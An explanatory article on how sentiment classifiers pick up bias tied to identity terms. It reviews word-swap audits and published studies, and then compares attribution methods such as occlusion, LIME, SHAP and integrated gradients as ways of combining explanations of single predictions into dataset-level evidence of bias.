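# Using model explanations to find identity-term bias in sentiment classifiers

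## What is identity-term bias, and why does a single prediction not show it?

Sentiment analysis is the automatic rating of text as positive, negative or neutral. Companies use it on product reviews and customer messages, and researchers in public health and the social sciences use it on social media posts. A sentiment classifier, the program that does the rating, usually learns from texts that people have already labelled. It can also learn unintended associations, some of them with words for groups of people. For example, a classifier may score "I am a gay man" lower than "I am a tall man", although neither sentence expresses a feeling.

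An identity term is a word that names or signals a social group, such as "gay", "Muslim", "deaf" or a first name common in one group. A sentiment classifier has identity-term bias when such a term moves the score in a way that the meaning of the text does not warrant. A single prediction does not show this, because a low score for a text containing an identity term can have several causes other than bias, and they are hard to rule out from one text.

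### From words to a score

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, work through a very small classifier of film reviews. It turns each review into six numbers, among them a count of words from a list of positive words and a count from a list of negative ones. Each number x has a weight w, and the classifier adds up the products together with a constant b:

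z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆ + b

Their sample review contains three positive words, each with a weight of 2.5, and two negative words, each with a weight of −5.0, which contribute 7.5 and −10 to z. The remaining features and the constant add about 3.3, so z is 0.83. The formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) then converts z to a number between 0 and 1, in this case 0.70. This is the sentiment score, the estimated probability that the review is positive. Because it is above the threshold of 0.5, the label is "positive". Other systems use other scales (Google Cloud's commercial service returns a score between −1.0 and 1.0), but they also produce a number first, and any label comes from applying a threshold to it.

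The weights start at zero, so every text scores 0.5 before training. After each labelled example, the learning algorithm adds to each weight a small step multiplied by (label − score) and by the feature's value, where the label is 1 for a positive text and 0 for a negative one. If each word is its own feature, a word absent from the text has the value 0, so only the weights of words in the text change, whether or not those words had anything to do with the label.

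Suppose "gay" appears in eight negative reviews and two positive ones. Early in training, while all scores are still near 0.5, each review changes the word's weight by about the same amount. Eight reviews lower it and two raise it, so the weight becomes negative even though no reviewer used the word as a criticism. Later examples may correct this, fully or partly depending on the data. Once words such as "boring" and "awful" have large enough weights to account for the negative reviews by themselves, the errors shrink, and so do the changes to the weight of "gay".

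Most current classifiers are neural networks, which Jurafsky and Martin describe as many such units stacked in layers. In a network a word no longer has one fixed weight. Its effect depends on the words around it, and nobody can read that effect off a list. Explanation methods therefore estimate it. An attribution is the number that such a method assigns to one word as its contribution to one prediction. In the six-feature classifier the attribution of the two negative words is simply −10. In a network, the attribution of "gay" may be strongly negative in one sentence and close to zero in the next, which is one reason why a single explanation settles little. (It is also possible to skip the training and ask a large language model for a label, which raises problems of its own.)

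### Three things called "sentiment"

Jurafsky and Martin define sentiment as the orientation a writer expresses toward some object. That works well for film reviews, but in other texts the word can refer to at least three things: the writer's emotional state, the writer's attitude toward whoever or whatever the text is about, and the pleasantness of the events it describes. Mohammad (2016) distinguished these in *A Practical Guide to Sentiment Annotation* while working out what to ask the people who label training data. A politician who tweets about a rival's old scandal may be delighted and also hostile toward the rival. "The war has created millions of refugees" describes something terrible but doesn't show how the writer feels.

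In sentences with identity terms, the pleasantness of the event, the attitude toward the group and the writer's mood often differ. Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Procedural Fairness*, give the example "Muslims are grieving". The event is sad, but the sentence contains no hostility toward Muslims, and the writer's mood is unknown. A classifier that rates the pleasantness of events should give it a low score, which would not be evidence of bias. The score would be suspicious only if "Christians are grieving" scored clearly higher.

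Some sentences have no correct label to compare a prediction with. Mohammad lists "Supreme court judges in favor of gay marriage" among the texts that annotators find hard, since it is good or bad news depending on the reader's views.

The training labels for sentiment classifiers often do not keep these senses separate. In the simpler of Mohammad's two questionnaires, annotators identify only the kind of language the speaker is using, and Mohammad deliberately put negative emotion, criticism and descriptions of bad events into one category. This keeps labelling cheap, but a classifier trained on the answers also mixes the three. In the survey *Sentiment Analysis*, Mohammad (2020) adds that developers must decide beforehand whether a neutral report of a bad event counts as negative or neutral. Someone who buys the finished product may not know which the developers chose.

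Sentiment and attitude toward a group differ more in some kinds of sentence than in others. In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) introduced "regard", a measure of whether a text makes a group look good or bad, and had annotators label about 300 machine-written sentences for both regard and overall sentiment. "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone" is negative in sentiment but positive in regard, so a low sentiment score doesn't necessarily indicate hostility. In sentences about how a person was known or described, the two labels had a rank correlation of 0.95. The correlation fell to 0.70 in sentences about occupations, because their wording is mostly neutral and regard depends on what people think of the job. Two popular sentiment analysers rated "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral, so a sentiment score can also miss contempt.

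### Toxicity and hate speech

Much of the research on identity terms concerns two related tasks, detecting toxicity and detecting hate speech. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion. A hate-speech classifier is meant to detect language that attacks or demeans people because of a protected characteristic, such as religion or disability. Like sentiment classifiers, both kinds of classifier learn from labelled examples and produce a score that is compared with a threshold. An identity term can acquire an unwanted weight in the same way, but the harmful score is a high one in these tasks and a low one in sentiment analysis.

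Negative and abusive content overlap only partly. In *HierSentNet*, Alve, Naznin and colleagues (2024) tested whether sentiment scores help a classifier label tweets as hateful, merely offensive or neither. On a collection of 24,783 tweets, the scores made no significant difference, because hateful and offensive tweets are almost equally negative. The scores did help on another collection, where the task was to separate offensive from inoffensive posts. Negativity therefore distinguishes abuse from ordinary talk fairly well but is nearly useless for distinguishing kinds of abuse. Nejadgholi and colleagues also point to insults that contain a positive word, such as "You are so smart for a woman".

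Because of this difference, evidence about toxicity classifiers only partly applies to sentiment classifiers. A toxicity classifier that flags "Muslims are grieving" is clearly wrong, but a sentiment classifier that scores the same sentence low may be right. Findings about toxicity are good evidence that classifiers pick up associations with identity terms and that a given method can detect them, but poor evidence of how often sentiment classifiers pick up such associations.

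### One low score and four hundred

Suppose a classifier gives "My gay neighbour borrowed a ladder" a score of 0.44. Nothing in the sentence is negative, so 0.5 or a little above would seem right. The word "gay" may have lowered the score, but "borrowed" may have done so too, or the model may be imprecise.

An obvious next step is to change the identity term and compare the predictions. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) ask how a prediction would change if the text referred to a different group. They report toxicity classifiers that rate "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as non-toxic. Two texts that differ only in the identity term form a counterfactual pair, and the difference between their scores is the counterfactual gap. If "My straight neighbour borrowed a ladder" scores 0.52, the gap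 is −0.08. The rest of the sentence can't explain this gap, because it is the same in both texts.

This is still only one pair, and a classifier's score shifts when almost any word changes. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) changed the place names in tweets addressed to airlines, which should not affect the sentiment, and Google's commercial model failed 20.8% of the tests. Suppose that swapping two harmless adjectives in the invented classifier, such as "tall" for "short", typically moves the score up or down by 0.10, with an average change of zero. A gap of −0.08 would then be within the normal variation.

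Now repeat the gay/straight swap in 400 different sentences and let the average gap be −0.06. That is smaller than the gap in the first pair, and far stronger evidence. Chance wobbles cancel when averaged: over 400 sentences their mean would typically stray from zero by only 0.10/√400, or 0.005, and the observed shift is twelve times that. (The sentences must really differ. Four hundred near-copies of one sentence would be worth hardly more than one.)

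Dataset-level bias is a systematic association of this kind between identity terms and a model's outputs over many texts. Averaging the scores of every text that mentions a group is not enough to find it, because the texts may be about grim subjects. *Multilingual Cross-domain Perspectives on Online Hate Speech* (2018) describes sentiment dictionaries that mark neutral South African political writing as negative merely because it contains the word "apartheid". Averaging removes noise but not the effect of such words. One has to isolate the identity term's contribution, either by swapping the term or by combining its attributions over all the texts in which it occurs.

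Dataset-level bias differs from training-data imbalance, in which an identity term occurs more often under one label than another in the training texts, as "gay" does in the ten reviews above. Anyone with the training data can find the imbalance by counting, without running a model. The bias shows in the model's behaviour, so an outsider can find it without seeing the training data. The imbalance can cause the bias, but either can exist without the other. The imbalance may do no harm if other words account for the labels well enough. Jurafsky and Martin also list other sources of bias: prejudice among the people who labelled the data, word lists, components trained earlier on other text, and the model's training objective.

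### Why a good test result can hide it

Developers normally judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of texts it labels correctly, on a test set of labelled texts kept out of training. But the test set commonly comes from the same collection as the training set, and Ribeiro and colleagues write that such held-out data "contain the same biases as the training data".

In a second invented example, a test set has 10,000 reviews, of which 100 mention the word "gay", 90 of them negative and 10 positive. Classifier A labels every review containing "gay" as negative. Classifier B ignores the word and uses the rest of the text, correctly labeling 90% of the negative reviews and 90% of the positive ones. Both get 90 of the 100 right, so if they do equally well on the other 9,900, their overall accuracy is identical. But A mislabels all 10 positive reviews that mention "gay", while B mislabels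 only one. If 95 of the 100 reviews had been negative, A would have had the higher accuracy, and a developer choosing by accuracy would have picked it.

Machine-learning researchers call reliance on rules like A's shortcut learning. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a widely used fake-news collection, follows Geirhos and colleagues in defining it as reliance on decision rules that succeed on benchmark data and fail when the data change. Real sentiment classifiers can have this problem. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a version of BERT, a widely used language model, that had reached 92.7% accuracy on film reviews. On simple sentences of the form "I am a ___ woman", it always predicted negative for "black", "atheist", "gay" and "lesbian", and positive for "Asian" and "straight". Dixon and colleagues found that a biased toxicity model and a corrected one scored almost the same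 on an ordinary test set (0.960 and 0.959, where 1 means a perfect ranking).

Accuracy also doesn't reflect shifts in scores that are too small to change labels. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes a model whose scores for one group are all somewhat too high. A single threshold still separates the toxic comments from the harmless ones without error, so the model's accuracy can be perfect. The shift matters when someone uses the scores directly, for instance to decide which comments to look at first.

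### A biased model and an unfair use

How much harm a skewed score does, and to whom, depends on how people use it. Dixon and colleagues therefore distinguish unintended bias from unfairness. Every classifier has some bias that its makers intend. A toxicity model, for example, should give toxic comments higher scores. By their definition, a model has unintended bias if it performs better for comments containing some identity terms than for comments containing others. Unfairness is a harmful effect on people that results from how the model is used.

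"Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification" gives the example of a model that scores comments containing "gay" above a toxicity threshold whether or not they are toxic. If a website automatically removes everything above the threshold, it removes the comments of people who want to write about gay life. If moderators instead review every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, those comments appear earlier, which disadvantages everyone who did not use the word. If the site publishes reviewed comments in batches, the bias may have no unfair effect on commenters.

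The same reversal can happen with sentiment scores. A hotel chain's classifier might mark down any message containing "deaf". If the chain answers its unhappiest customers first, guests who say they are deaf get quicker replies. If it uses the scores to choose which reviews to display, those guests' reviews disappear from the page. The model's skew is the same in both cases, and an explanation or a word swap can detect it but can't show how the hotel uses the scores.

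## Which sentiment systems have been found to score identity terms negatively?

Google's Cloud Natural Language API, a commercial service that developers build into their own programs, gave negative scores to sentences containing some identity terms when a reporter tested it in October 2017. According to Motherboard's *Google's Sentiment Analyzer Thinks Being Gay Is Bad* (2017), it rated "I'm Christian" positive, "I'm a Sikh" more positive, and "I'm a Jew" slightly negative. It also rated sentences about being homosexual and about being a gay black woman negative, and a sentence about being a dog neutral.

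Two other outlets published scores on the service's scale of −1 to 1. Engadget's *Google's sentiment analysis API is just as biased as humans* (2017) gives 0 for "I'm straight", −0.2 for "I'm gay" and −0.4 for "I'm homosexual". Mashable's *Google's AI has some seriously messed up opinions about homosexuality* (2017) gives 0.1 for "I'm straight", −0.1 for "I'm queer" and −0.5 for "I'm a homosexual". The extra "a" may explain part of the difference between the two "homosexual" scores, but the service was also changing. Shortly after the first article appeared, Mashable saw "I'm black" rise from −0.1 to 0.0 and "I'm a jew" fall from −0.1 to −0.2.

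Google confirmed the problem and apologized. "We don't always get it right," a spokesperson wrote, adding that the company would "correct this specific case". Google declined to explain how it had trained the service. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, told Motherboard that each problem is easy to get around, but that doing so systematically is very difficult.

About a dozen single sentences are weak evidence of dataset-level bias, and these reports don't show how large the effect was across ordinary texts. The sentences are still useful evidence because they express no feeling and each has a close counterpart about another group. Motherboard also found that the service reliably scored people's names and genders as neutral, so it did not score every kind of identity term negatively.

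### Two hundred systems, one set of sentences

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, tested far more systems on far more sentences. They used a research competition in which 50 teams built programs to rate tweets. One task was to rate sentiment, or how positive the writer's state of mind was, from 0 to 1. Four others were to rate the intensity of the writer's anger, fear, joy or sadness. The teams made 219 submissions in all. Each team also had to run its system on a second set of sentences "of unknown origin", and learned only after the competition that these were a bias test.

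That second set, the Equity Evaluation Corpus, contains 8,640 sentences built from eleven templates. Seven templates have slots for a person and an emotion word, as in "The conversation with ___ was ___". The other four have only a person slot, as in "I saw ___ in the market". Sixty expressions fit the person slot: 20 first names common among African Americans (Ebony, Darnell), 20 common among European Americans (Amanda, Adam), and ten pairs such as "my sister" and "my brother". Each of the seven templates with an emotion slot takes 20 emotion words, so together they produce 8,400 sentences (7 × 20 × 60). The other four produce 240 (4 × 60).

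To measure race bias, Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared each system's average score for African American names with its average for European American names, in each of the 144 combinations of template and emotion word. For gender, they compared 1,584 pairs of scores. They then used a paired t-test to check whether the average difference was further from zero than the scatter of the differences would explain. They ran two tests on each of 219 submissions, or 438 in total, so about 22 would look significant by chance at the usual threshold of 0.05 even if no system were biased. They therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, lowering it to about 0.0001.

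Most systems still failed. The race results were:

| Task | Submissions | Higher for African American names | Higher for European American names | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 36 | 4 | 29 | 3 |
| Joy | 45 | 7 | 30 | 8 |
| Anger | 46 | 28 | 7 | 11 |
| Fear | 46 | 29 | 12 | 5 |
| Sadness | 46 | 35 | 5 | 6 |

African American names tended to raise the scores for unpleasant emotions and lower those for pleasant ones. The results for gender were less consistent. Of the 36 systems, 22 gave higher sentiment scores to sentences about women, nine gave higher scores to sentences about men, and five showed no significant difference.

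The average gaps were small, at most 0.03 among systems with a significant bias and smaller still for race. In the pairs where the 29 systems that favoured European American names scored African American names lower, the average gap was 0.011. A shift of that size will rarely change a label, but it would show in an average over thousands of texts. Single pairs could differ much more, by up to 0.34, excluding one very poor system whose gaps on the emotion tasks covered the whole range from −1 to 1.

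Some systems passed the gender test even though gender words changed their scores, because differences in opposite directions cancelled out. On anger, 12 systems showed no significant difference between women and men, yet they scored the woman higher by an average of 0.042 in some pairs and lower by an average of 0.043 in others. For the 21 systems that scored women significantly higher overall, these averages were only 0.019 and 0.014. The other three emotion tasks show the same pattern. For example, a system that scores "my aunt" 0.04 above "my uncle" and "my wife" 0.04 below "my husband" has an average gap of zero and passes, although gender words change its scores more than those of a system that fails. Most of the systems that passed had also done badly on the ordinary tweets, so general imprecision is a likely reason. On race and sentiment, by contrast, the three systems without a significant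 difference had average gaps of only 0.001 to 0.002, so the names had little or no effect on their scores.

The number of sentences also affects how many systems appear unbiased. When Kiritchenko and Mohammad kept only the templates without emotion words, 31 of the 36 sentiment systems showed no significant gender difference, compared with five on the full set. The gaps were, if anything, slightly larger, but a t-test has much less power to detect them with 44 comparisons than with 1,584.

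The organisers' simple baseline, which counts single words and learns only from the competition's tweets, helps to locate the source of the bias. On sentiment it scored African American names higher than European American names, while 29 of the 36 submissions did the opposite. It also differed from the majority on anger, fear and sadness. Its race gaps were tiny, with a spread of less than 0.002, compared with up to 0.15 for other sentiment systems, so it learned almost nothing about these names from the tweets. The teams' preference for European American names therefore probably came in large part from the resources they added: sentiment dictionaries, networks trained earlier on other text, and word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers learned from a large text collection. (Robyn Speer had explored this source of bias in a simple classifier a year earlier.) This is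 an inference, since Kiritchenko and Mohammad didn't know in detail what each team had used, and they point out that the learning method can also strengthen or reverse a bias in the data. For gender, the tweets are a more plausible source. The baseline's gender gaps had a spread of 0.09 to 0.2, and on sentiment it scored women higher, as most submissions did.

### Countries, age and disability

Competition entries are mostly research prototypes, but similar results exist for tools in everyday use. One is a version of DistilBERT, a smaller and faster relative of BERT, that was further trained on film reviews. People downloaded it from the model-sharing site Hugging Face about 3.7 million times in one month of 2023. Hugging Face's description, *DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2*, warns users that the model's score for the sentence "This film was filmed in ___" depends on the country named.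 The model gives a 0.89 probability that the text is positive when the country is "France" and 0.08 when it is "Afghanistan".

The sentence expresses no opinion of the film, so the gap of 0.81 is plainly an error. It is harder to tell whether the model consistently treats Afghanistan this way, because it gives extreme scores to many harmless sentences. Its only labels are positive and negative, so it must assign one of them even to a neutral sentence. Language Log's *Annals of AI bias* (2023) reports that, in suggestions about where to eat, Indian food scored positive while Cantonese, Polish and Tunisian food scored more than 95% negative. But barbecue also scored more than 95% negative, and "Let's go eat babies" scored 97% positive. One template can therefore show that such a model makes errors, but not that it is biased against a nationality.

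In *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (2018), Díaz, Johnson and colleagues tested 15 popular sentiment tools for age bias. They took 121 sentences containing "old", "older" or "oldest" from a community of older bloggers, many of whom were arguing against age discrimination, and replaced the word with "young", "younger" or "youngest". The tools were 66% more likely to rate the "young" versions positive rather than neutral. The likelihood of a negative rating did not change significantly.

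Díaz and colleagues report the 1.66 figure for all the tools together. In their regression, however, the effect is multiplied by 0.59 for tools that learn from labelled text instead of looking words up in a list. That gives 1.66 × 0.59 = 0.98, or practically no effect, so the preference for "young" came mainly from word lists. Individually, only four of the 15 tools were significantly more likely to rate the "young" sentences positive, and one was significantly more likely to rate them negative.

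In a second experiment, Díaz and colleagues tested words with a less direct link to age. They used word embeddings to find an "older" and a "younger" relative of each of 500 common adjectives. Sentences with the "older" words were about 9% less likely to be rated positive than sentences with a control word, and sentences with the "younger" words were about 9% more likely. This is weaker evidence of bias in the sentiment tools. For example, the "older" relative of "stubborn" was "obstinate" and the "younger" one was "courageous". A tool that scores "courageous" higher is correct, and the bias is in the embeddings that produced the pair.

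They also trained a classifier on more than a million tweets, and it scored "young" sentences 0.067 higher on average than "old" sentences. When they removed the 13,781 tweets that contained "old" or "young" and retrained it, the gap shrank to 0.006. This drop was nearly inevitable, because a model that counts words gives no weight to a word absent from its training data, but it confirms that the labels on those tweets had produced the gap.

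Disability terms give some of the largest gaps on record. Venkit and Wilson noticed the problem in TextBlob, a free programming library. As they reported in *Identification of Bias Against People with Disabilities in Sentiment Analysis* (2021), it scores "My neighbour is a tall person" at 0.00 and the same sentence with "blind" at −0.50. With "black" the score is −0.16. Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2023), in *Automated Ableism*, followed this up with real posts about disability from Twitter and Reddit. They replaced "disability" and "disabled" with terms from four groups, which gave 4,201 sentences, and compared the mean scores:

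| Tool | Clinical terms ("hearing loss", "depression") | Everyday terms ("deaf", "blind", "autistic") | Terms for people without a disability ("neurotypical") | Common adjectives ("good", "big") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBlob | 0.05 | −0.18 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| VADER | −0.27 | −0.13 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| DistilBERT | −0.44 | −0.41 | −0.12 | −0.08 |
| Google | −0.09 | −0.04 | −0.01 | −0.03 |

The third column of scores is the fairest baseline, because the common adjectives include "good" and "great". Compared with that column, TextBlob's score is 0.50 lower for the everyday terms, and DistilBERT's is about 0.3 lower for both kinds of disability term. VADER, which combines a word list with rules, shows the largest drop for the clinical terms. Some of these contain words like "loss" and "depression", which a word list can reasonably mark as negative in other sentences, but VADER also counts "loss"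 as negative when "hearing loss" only describes somebody. A negative score is much harder to defend for "deaf" or "autistic" than for "depression", since a text about depression does concern something unpleasant.

Venkit and colleagues tested Google's service too, some years after its apology, and found small gaps. They also built 1,920 test sentences from templates such as "I have a ___ friend" and measured how far each term moved the score from that of a sentence with no such term. The clinical terms lowered Google's score by 0.04, a statistically significant drop, and they count the service among the biased tools. But the common adjectives lowered the score by 0.05, so this part of the test gives little reason to think that Google's model is biased against disability in particular.

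### Languages other than English

Nearly all of these results concern English. In *Bias Beyond English*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues (2023) worked with native speakers to translate Kiritchenko and Mohammad's templates into Japanese, Chinese, German and Spanish, adapting them where a literal translation would have sounded odd. They trained sentiment models for each language on Amazon reviews rated one to five stars. Some were simple word-count models trained only on the reviews, while others started from a language model already trained on a large amount of general text. They measured bias as the average difference in predicted stars between the two sentences of a pair.

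Gender bias appeared in all the languages, often against men. Bias against ethnic minorities or migrants appeared in all the languages tested for it, which did not include Chinese because the researchers lacked suitable terms. The English models tended to show the least bias, but part of this difference may come from the test. The English pairs contrast first names, while most of the German and Japanese pairs contrast a phrase such as "the Korean person" with "that person" or a pronoun. Nobody knows how much each kind of swap would change the score of an unbiased but imprecise model.

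The word-count models were the most biased in every language. The German one often jumped from "very positive" to "very negative" when a minority term appeared. The pretrained models made many small changes instead, which in Japanese still added up to a bias against minorities. In the 2018 competition, by contrast, the added resources seemed to bring in the race bias, but both results can be true. A model that has seen only a few thousand uses of a word may pick up an accidental association, and pretraining on more text dilutes such accidents but adds associations of its own. The word-count models were also worse at the task. In Japanese, their F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, was 0.38, compared with 0.62 for the pretrained models.

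*How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (Das, Guha and Semaan, 2025) reports a much larger audit, of Bengali classifiers. The researchers trained two language models on each of 19 public sets of labelled Bengali texts, then tested the resulting 38 sentiment classifiers on tens of thousands of sentence pairs. Some pairs name a group outright, while others only hint at it. In one pair that only hints, both sentences mean "Water is an important element of the environment", but one uses *pani*, the usual word for water in Bangladesh, and the other uses *jol*, the usual word in India. One classifier scored the *pani* sentence at 0.98 and the *jol* sentence at 0.11.

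Of the 38 classifiers, 61% gave significantly higher scores to male identities and 24% to female ones. For religion, 61% favoured Muslim and 24% Hindu identities, and for nationality, 50% favoured Bangladeshi and 26% Indian ones. These percentages don't measure the size of the gaps, and with so many pairs even a very small gap can be significant. When Das and colleagues tested the labels instead of the scores, the share of classifiers with a gender bias fell from 85% to 24%, and the shares for religion and nationality fell similarly.

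(The word "bias" has another use in this field. John P. (2026), in *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification*, found that three large language models recognised 99.2% of negative French reviews but at most 94.4% of positive ones. That is a tilt toward negative labels in general, and has nothing to do with groups of people.)

### Which older findings still hold?

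*BTC-SAM* (Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest check on recent models. It tested 14 popular models from Hugging Face, some of which label emotions or rate financial news. A chatbot wrote the test sentences, rewrote each one for other groups, and produced paraphrases. A model failed a test case if its label changed, or its score moved by more than 0.2, between any two versions. All 14 models failed some cases for each of seven kinds of identity, including age and sexual orientation. The 2018 finding that identity terms alone change the scores of many different systems therefore still held in 2025.

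The 2018 test sentences in the Equity Evaluation Corpus can miss bias that newer sentences detect. A widely used model for Twitter posts failed only 1.3% of the corpus's gender cases and 2.5% of its race cases. On the new sentences, it failed 10.9% of the gender cases, 27.5% of the disability cases and 29.7% of the nationality cases. However, a model for financial tweets did worse on the old sentences, failing 24.6% of the old gender cases and 7.2% of the new ones.

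These failure rates don't show which group received more negative scores. Nationality cases also have more chances to fail, because a case with five nationalities allows ten comparisons and a case with "he" and "she" allows only one. Some versions of a case differ in more than the identity term, as when a blind student makes "tactile paintings" and an autistic student makes "vibrant" ones.

The DistilBERT model with the Afghanistan problem had the lowest failure rate of all 14 models on the new nationality sentences, at 3.0%. One possible reason is that Afghanistan was not among the five nationalities tested. Another is that most of the sentences the chatbot first wrote were clearly positive, and a model with two labels and extreme scores will put nearly all versions of such a sentence close to 1, whatever the nationality. The country example and the low failure rate are both correct, but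 neither would be a good basis for choosing a model.

*A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity* (Barriere and Cifuentes, 2024) is a better source for the direction of the bias. Barriere and Cifuentes replaced the names of people in 8,891 real English tweets with common names from 15 countries, 50 times per country, and ran the results through a multilingual Twitter sentiment model with more than four million downloads a month. Names from every country made the scores more negative than those of the original tweets, probably because a random name often doesn't suit its tweet, so only the differences between countries are informative. The score, which is the probability of "positive" minus that of "negative", fell by 1.35 percentage points with American names, 1.43 with British, 2.33 with Turkish and 2.70 with Indian ones. As in 2018, the average effect of a name is small and favours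 names from English-speaking countries. But tweets with British names were the most likely to trigger a hate-speech classifier in the same study, which is one more reason not to infer sentiment bias from results on hate speech.

The older results generalise worst for gender. Most of the English systems from 2018 scored women higher, while most of the Bengali classifiers scored men higher, so the direction of the bias has to be measured separately for each model and language.

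Google can change its service at any time, and the individual scores reported in October 2017 came from a version that was already changing within days. A downloaded model file stays the same, so anyone running the same copy of DistilBERT should still get 0.08 for Afghanistan.

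## How are explanations of single predictions combined into evidence about a whole dataset?

Most of the evidence so far comes from swapping words in prepared sentences, which can detect bias only against groups that the test's designers thought to include. Researchers can instead explain ordinary texts. An explanation method gives each word in a text an attribution for its effect on the score, and a word's aggregated attribution combines these values over all the texts in which it occurs. After explaining thousands of texts, a researcher can rank the whole vocabulary by aggregated attribution and check where the identity terms fall.

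Few researchers have combined explanations of single predictions into evidence about a whole dataset. For *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models* (2022), Balkır, Kiritchenko and colleagues searched the main archive of language-processing papers for work that used explanations to study social bias. They found only a handful of studies, nearly all on hate speech, and most of these explained a few example texts to illustrate the bias. They concluded that the field still needed principled methods for combining explanations. One difficulty is that explanation methods give the same word different attributions, largely because they treat a "missing" word differently.

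### One sentence, several attributions

Suppose an invented sentiment classifier gives these scores:

- "My colleague": 0.60
- "My gay colleague": 0.55
- "My colleague complained": 0.50
- "My gay colleague complained": 0.30

The word "gay" lowers the score by 0.05 on its own and "complained" lowers it by 0.10, but together they lower it by 0.30. The extra 0.15 comes from their combination, and explanation methods differ in how they divide it between the two words.

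A linear model, such as the six-feature classifier of film reviews, has no combinations to divide. The attribution of a word is its weight multiplied by its count, so a missing word simply counts as zero. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give a version that compares the count with its average over many texts:

φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ])

Here wᵢ is the word's weight, xᵢ its count in this text and E[xᵢ] its average count. If "gay" has a weight of −0.8 and an average count of 0.02, its attribution is −0.784 in a text that contains it once. In a text without it, the attribution is +0.016, because the word lowers scores and its count is below average.

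**Occlusion** works on any model. One removes the word and records the change:

φᵢ = f(text) − f(text without word i)

This gives −0.20 for "gay" (0.30 − 0.50) and −0.25 for "complained" (0.30 − 0.55). The sum is −0.45, more than the whole drop, because each removal counts the effect of combining the two words in full. One removes a word by deleting it or replacing it with a mask or padding symbol. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, object that both methods can produce texts unlike anything the classifier was trained on. The score may then change because the text is odd rather than because the word mattered.

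**LIME** (short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations") removes many combinations of words. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, delete random subsets of the words, have the classifier score each shortened text z, and fit a linear model g to the scores. The fit minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where the weight π(z) is larger for texts that are more similar to the original. The coefficients of g are the attributions, and the user can limit how many words receive one. A missing word is again a deleted word, usually with other words deleted too. In the example, let the full sentence have a weight of 1, the two texts that lack one of the words 0.5, and "My colleague" 0.25. The fit then gives −0.15 for "gay" and −0.20 for "complained". If the weights fall off more steeply, these numbers move toward those from occlusion, so a setting that few users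 ever look at affects the result.

**SHAP** uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The words are the players and the score is the payoff:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

M is the number of words, and the sum runs over every set S of words that doesn't include word i. This amounts to adding the words one at a time in every possible order and averaging the change that word i makes. Adding "gay" first changes the score by −0.05, and adding it after "complained" changes the score by −0.20, so its average is −0.125. The average for "complained" is −0.175, and the two averages add up to −0.30.

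Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions together. The attributions must add up to the difference between the prediction and a base value, features absent from the input must have an attribution of zero, and a word's attribution must not fall when the model changes so that the word contributes more. Their proof doesn't define f(S) when some words are missing, so they define it separately as the model's average output over all possible replacements for the missing words, given the remaining words. This average is hard to compute for text, so a common shortcut is to assume that words occur independently of each other, although they don't. An exact calculation also needs every subset of the words, over a million for a 20-word sentence, so software uses a sample of the subsets.

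**Gradient methods** need access to the network's internals, where each word is represented as a list of numbers. The gradient is the rate at which the score changes when one of these numbers changes very slightly. Calculating it doesn't require removing any words, but a classifier can be so confident that small changes barely affect its score, and then even a decisive word has a gradient near zero.

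Integrated gradients, a method by Sundararajan and colleagues, avoids this by starting from an uninformative baseline, often a row of zeros or padding symbols, and moving toward the real text in small steps. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, restate the definition:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here x is the text, x′ is the baseline and α goes from 0 to 1. Liu and Avci approximate the integral with 50 steps and, for each word, add up the results for the numbers that represent it. The baseline defines what a missing word is, and the points between the baseline and the real text don't correspond to any words. In the example, suppose each word's presence rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The gradient for "gay" is −0.05 at the start and −0.20 at the end, and its average over the path is −0.125.

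| Method | What stands in for a missing word | "gay" | "complained" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Nothing, or a mask | −0.20 | −0.25 | −0.45 |
| LIME | Nothing, often with other words gone too | −0.15 | −0.20 | −0.35 |
| SHAP | An average over possible contents | −0.125 | −0.175 | −0.30 |
| Integrated gradients | A baseline, approached gradually | −0.125 | −0.175 | −0.30 |

The SHAP calculation above deletes the missing words. SHAP and integrated gradients agree here because the example is simple, but in a real network they usually differ. All four rows describe the same classifier correctly. Experiments must determine which method is best at exposing bias, but an attribution of −0.20 from one method can't be compared with −0.125 from another.

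### From attributions to a ranking

The aggregation itself takes six steps:

1. Explain every text in a large collection, using one method with the same settings throughout.
2. Collect each word's attributions from all the texts in which it occurs.
3. Combine them into a signed mean and a mean absolute value.
4. Rank the words, leaving out those that occur too rarely.
5. Compare each identity term with control words of similar frequency that occur in similar contexts.
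6. Read the texts in which the identity term has its strongest attributions.

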